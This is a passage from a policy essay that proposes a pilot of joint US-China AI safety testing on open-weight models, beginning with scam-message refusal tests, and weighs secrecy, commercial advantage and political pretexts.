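Testing the same open-weight models is the best place to start. The institutes could use one Chinese model and one American model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss. Because the weights are public, neither country would reveal a capability that the other could not already measure. The institutes could agree on the exact model files, settings and scoring rules, and each could submit its results before seeing the other's.

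Suppose both institutes send the same 300 harmful requests to one model. If the Americans find that it complies with 94% and the Chinese find 90%, the gap is less than twice its standard error of about 2.2 points, so chance could explain it. Comparing the results request by request would detect smaller differences. If the Chinese find only 60%, the institutes almost certainly used different methods or marked the answers differently. They could then exchange logs for the requests they disagreed on, much as the American, British and Singaporean teams did after their maths test in 2024. Finding the cause together would probably build more confidence between the testers than getting identical scores at first.

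Online fraud would be a sensible first subject for a shared evaluation. In the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi named it among the areas where cooperation had already produced results, and Cai also lists AI-enabled fraud among the risks suitable for cooperation. A test could check whether models refuse to write scam messages in English and Mandarin. Both countries have victims, the questions would contain no state secrets, and both governments broadly agree on what counts as fraud. The test should exclude misleading political narratives because the two governments do not agree on how to define them.

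Such a test would show whether the institutes can produce the same number, which they would need to know before relying on each other for anything more dangerous. It would reveal nothing about Mythos or an unreleased Chinese model, but each side could then apply the protocol to its own closed models and publish the results. The other side could not verify those figures without inspections or secured hardware that rivals have yet to develop, but it would know what they were supposed to measure.

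### Secrets, advantage and pretexts

Sharing methods for testing models on dangerous subjects could teach the other side how to make its own models more dangerous. Singer would therefore bar testers from explaining how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data, and from sharing specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. This is prudent, but two institutes that conceal their prompts may be unable to explain why their scores differ. They can avoid this problem when testing for fraud, where it is safe to share everything. For biology, they may have to share only general methods, such as how to organise a red team, how many hours it should spend and how experts should mark the answers. Kyle Chan of Brookings likewise suggests starting with limited exchanges that reveal no sensitive details, according to EconoTimes, though he warns that distrust could obstruct even those.

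MacCarthy and Schonander also propose that the two countries exchange alignment techniques, which are methods for making models do what their users intend. That seems riskier than exchanging tests, because some safety techniques also make models perform better. A country that shared its best alignment methods might therefore strengthen its rival's products. A description of how to test whether a model helps fraudsters has much less commercial value.

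Developers would need to help set these limits, since they know which details reveal trade secrets. Singer wants the US government to work closely with them while staying aware of the companies' own interests. Developers should advise on what to withhold, but not on whether to cooperate, because a leading company may prefer that no foreign institute learns to test its products properly.

Either government might also use the talks to gain an advantage. American officials remember that Chinese delegates wanted to discuss export controls in Geneva. Chinese officials have grounds for suspicion too, since Washington tightened restrictions on advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. China Daily had complained the week before that the United States was promoting AI cooperation while restricting technology exports. Bessent insists that competition will not affect the understanding on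 military AI, but in the same interview he called Chinese models "dangerous" and blamed them for cyber attacks.

Even so, the leaders met and discussed AI days after the new restrictions. McGuire, who wants tougher controls, also thinks such controls need not prevent cooperation on safety. The most practical protection is to design the test so that it gives the two sides nothing to bargain over. If both institutes use public weights and harmless questions, neither needs a chip licence or a concession from the other, and either can leave without giving much away.

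The fear that safety is a pretext is harder to answer, because it is sometimes justified. Cai warns against using AI security as an all-purpose reason to restrict civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange. An American finding that Chinese models are easy to jailbreak could be accurate and still be used to argue for keeping them out of foreign markets. China could also cite its participation in tests as evidence of responsibility while asking for relief from chip controls. MacCarthy and Schonander address part of Cai's concern by advising the United States not to use the talks to press China to give up open-source models.

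Rules for the pilot could limit both kinds of misuse. Each side could write half of the questions, models from both countries would take the same test, and the institutes would publish one report on an agreed date, including any disagreements. The institutes could also state in advance that the results would not decide market access, though a later government could ignore that promise, and CAISI would still have the task of helping ensure American dominance in standards. Singapore might be a better host than either country, since its institute has led several joint tests and its proposal for an ISO/IEC standard already brings American and Chinese experts into the same committee.

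Including other countries would address another of Cai's objections, that AI governance could become a closed club of technological powers. Governments in Africa and Southeast Asia use both American and Chinese models and would benefit from results that neither country produced alone. They could also add questions in their own languages, as Kenya did in the Network's exercise. Too many participants could slow a first test, so the two institutes could reasonably begin with English and Mandarin, publish the protocol, and let other countries repeat the test before the protocol becomes a standard they had no part in writing.
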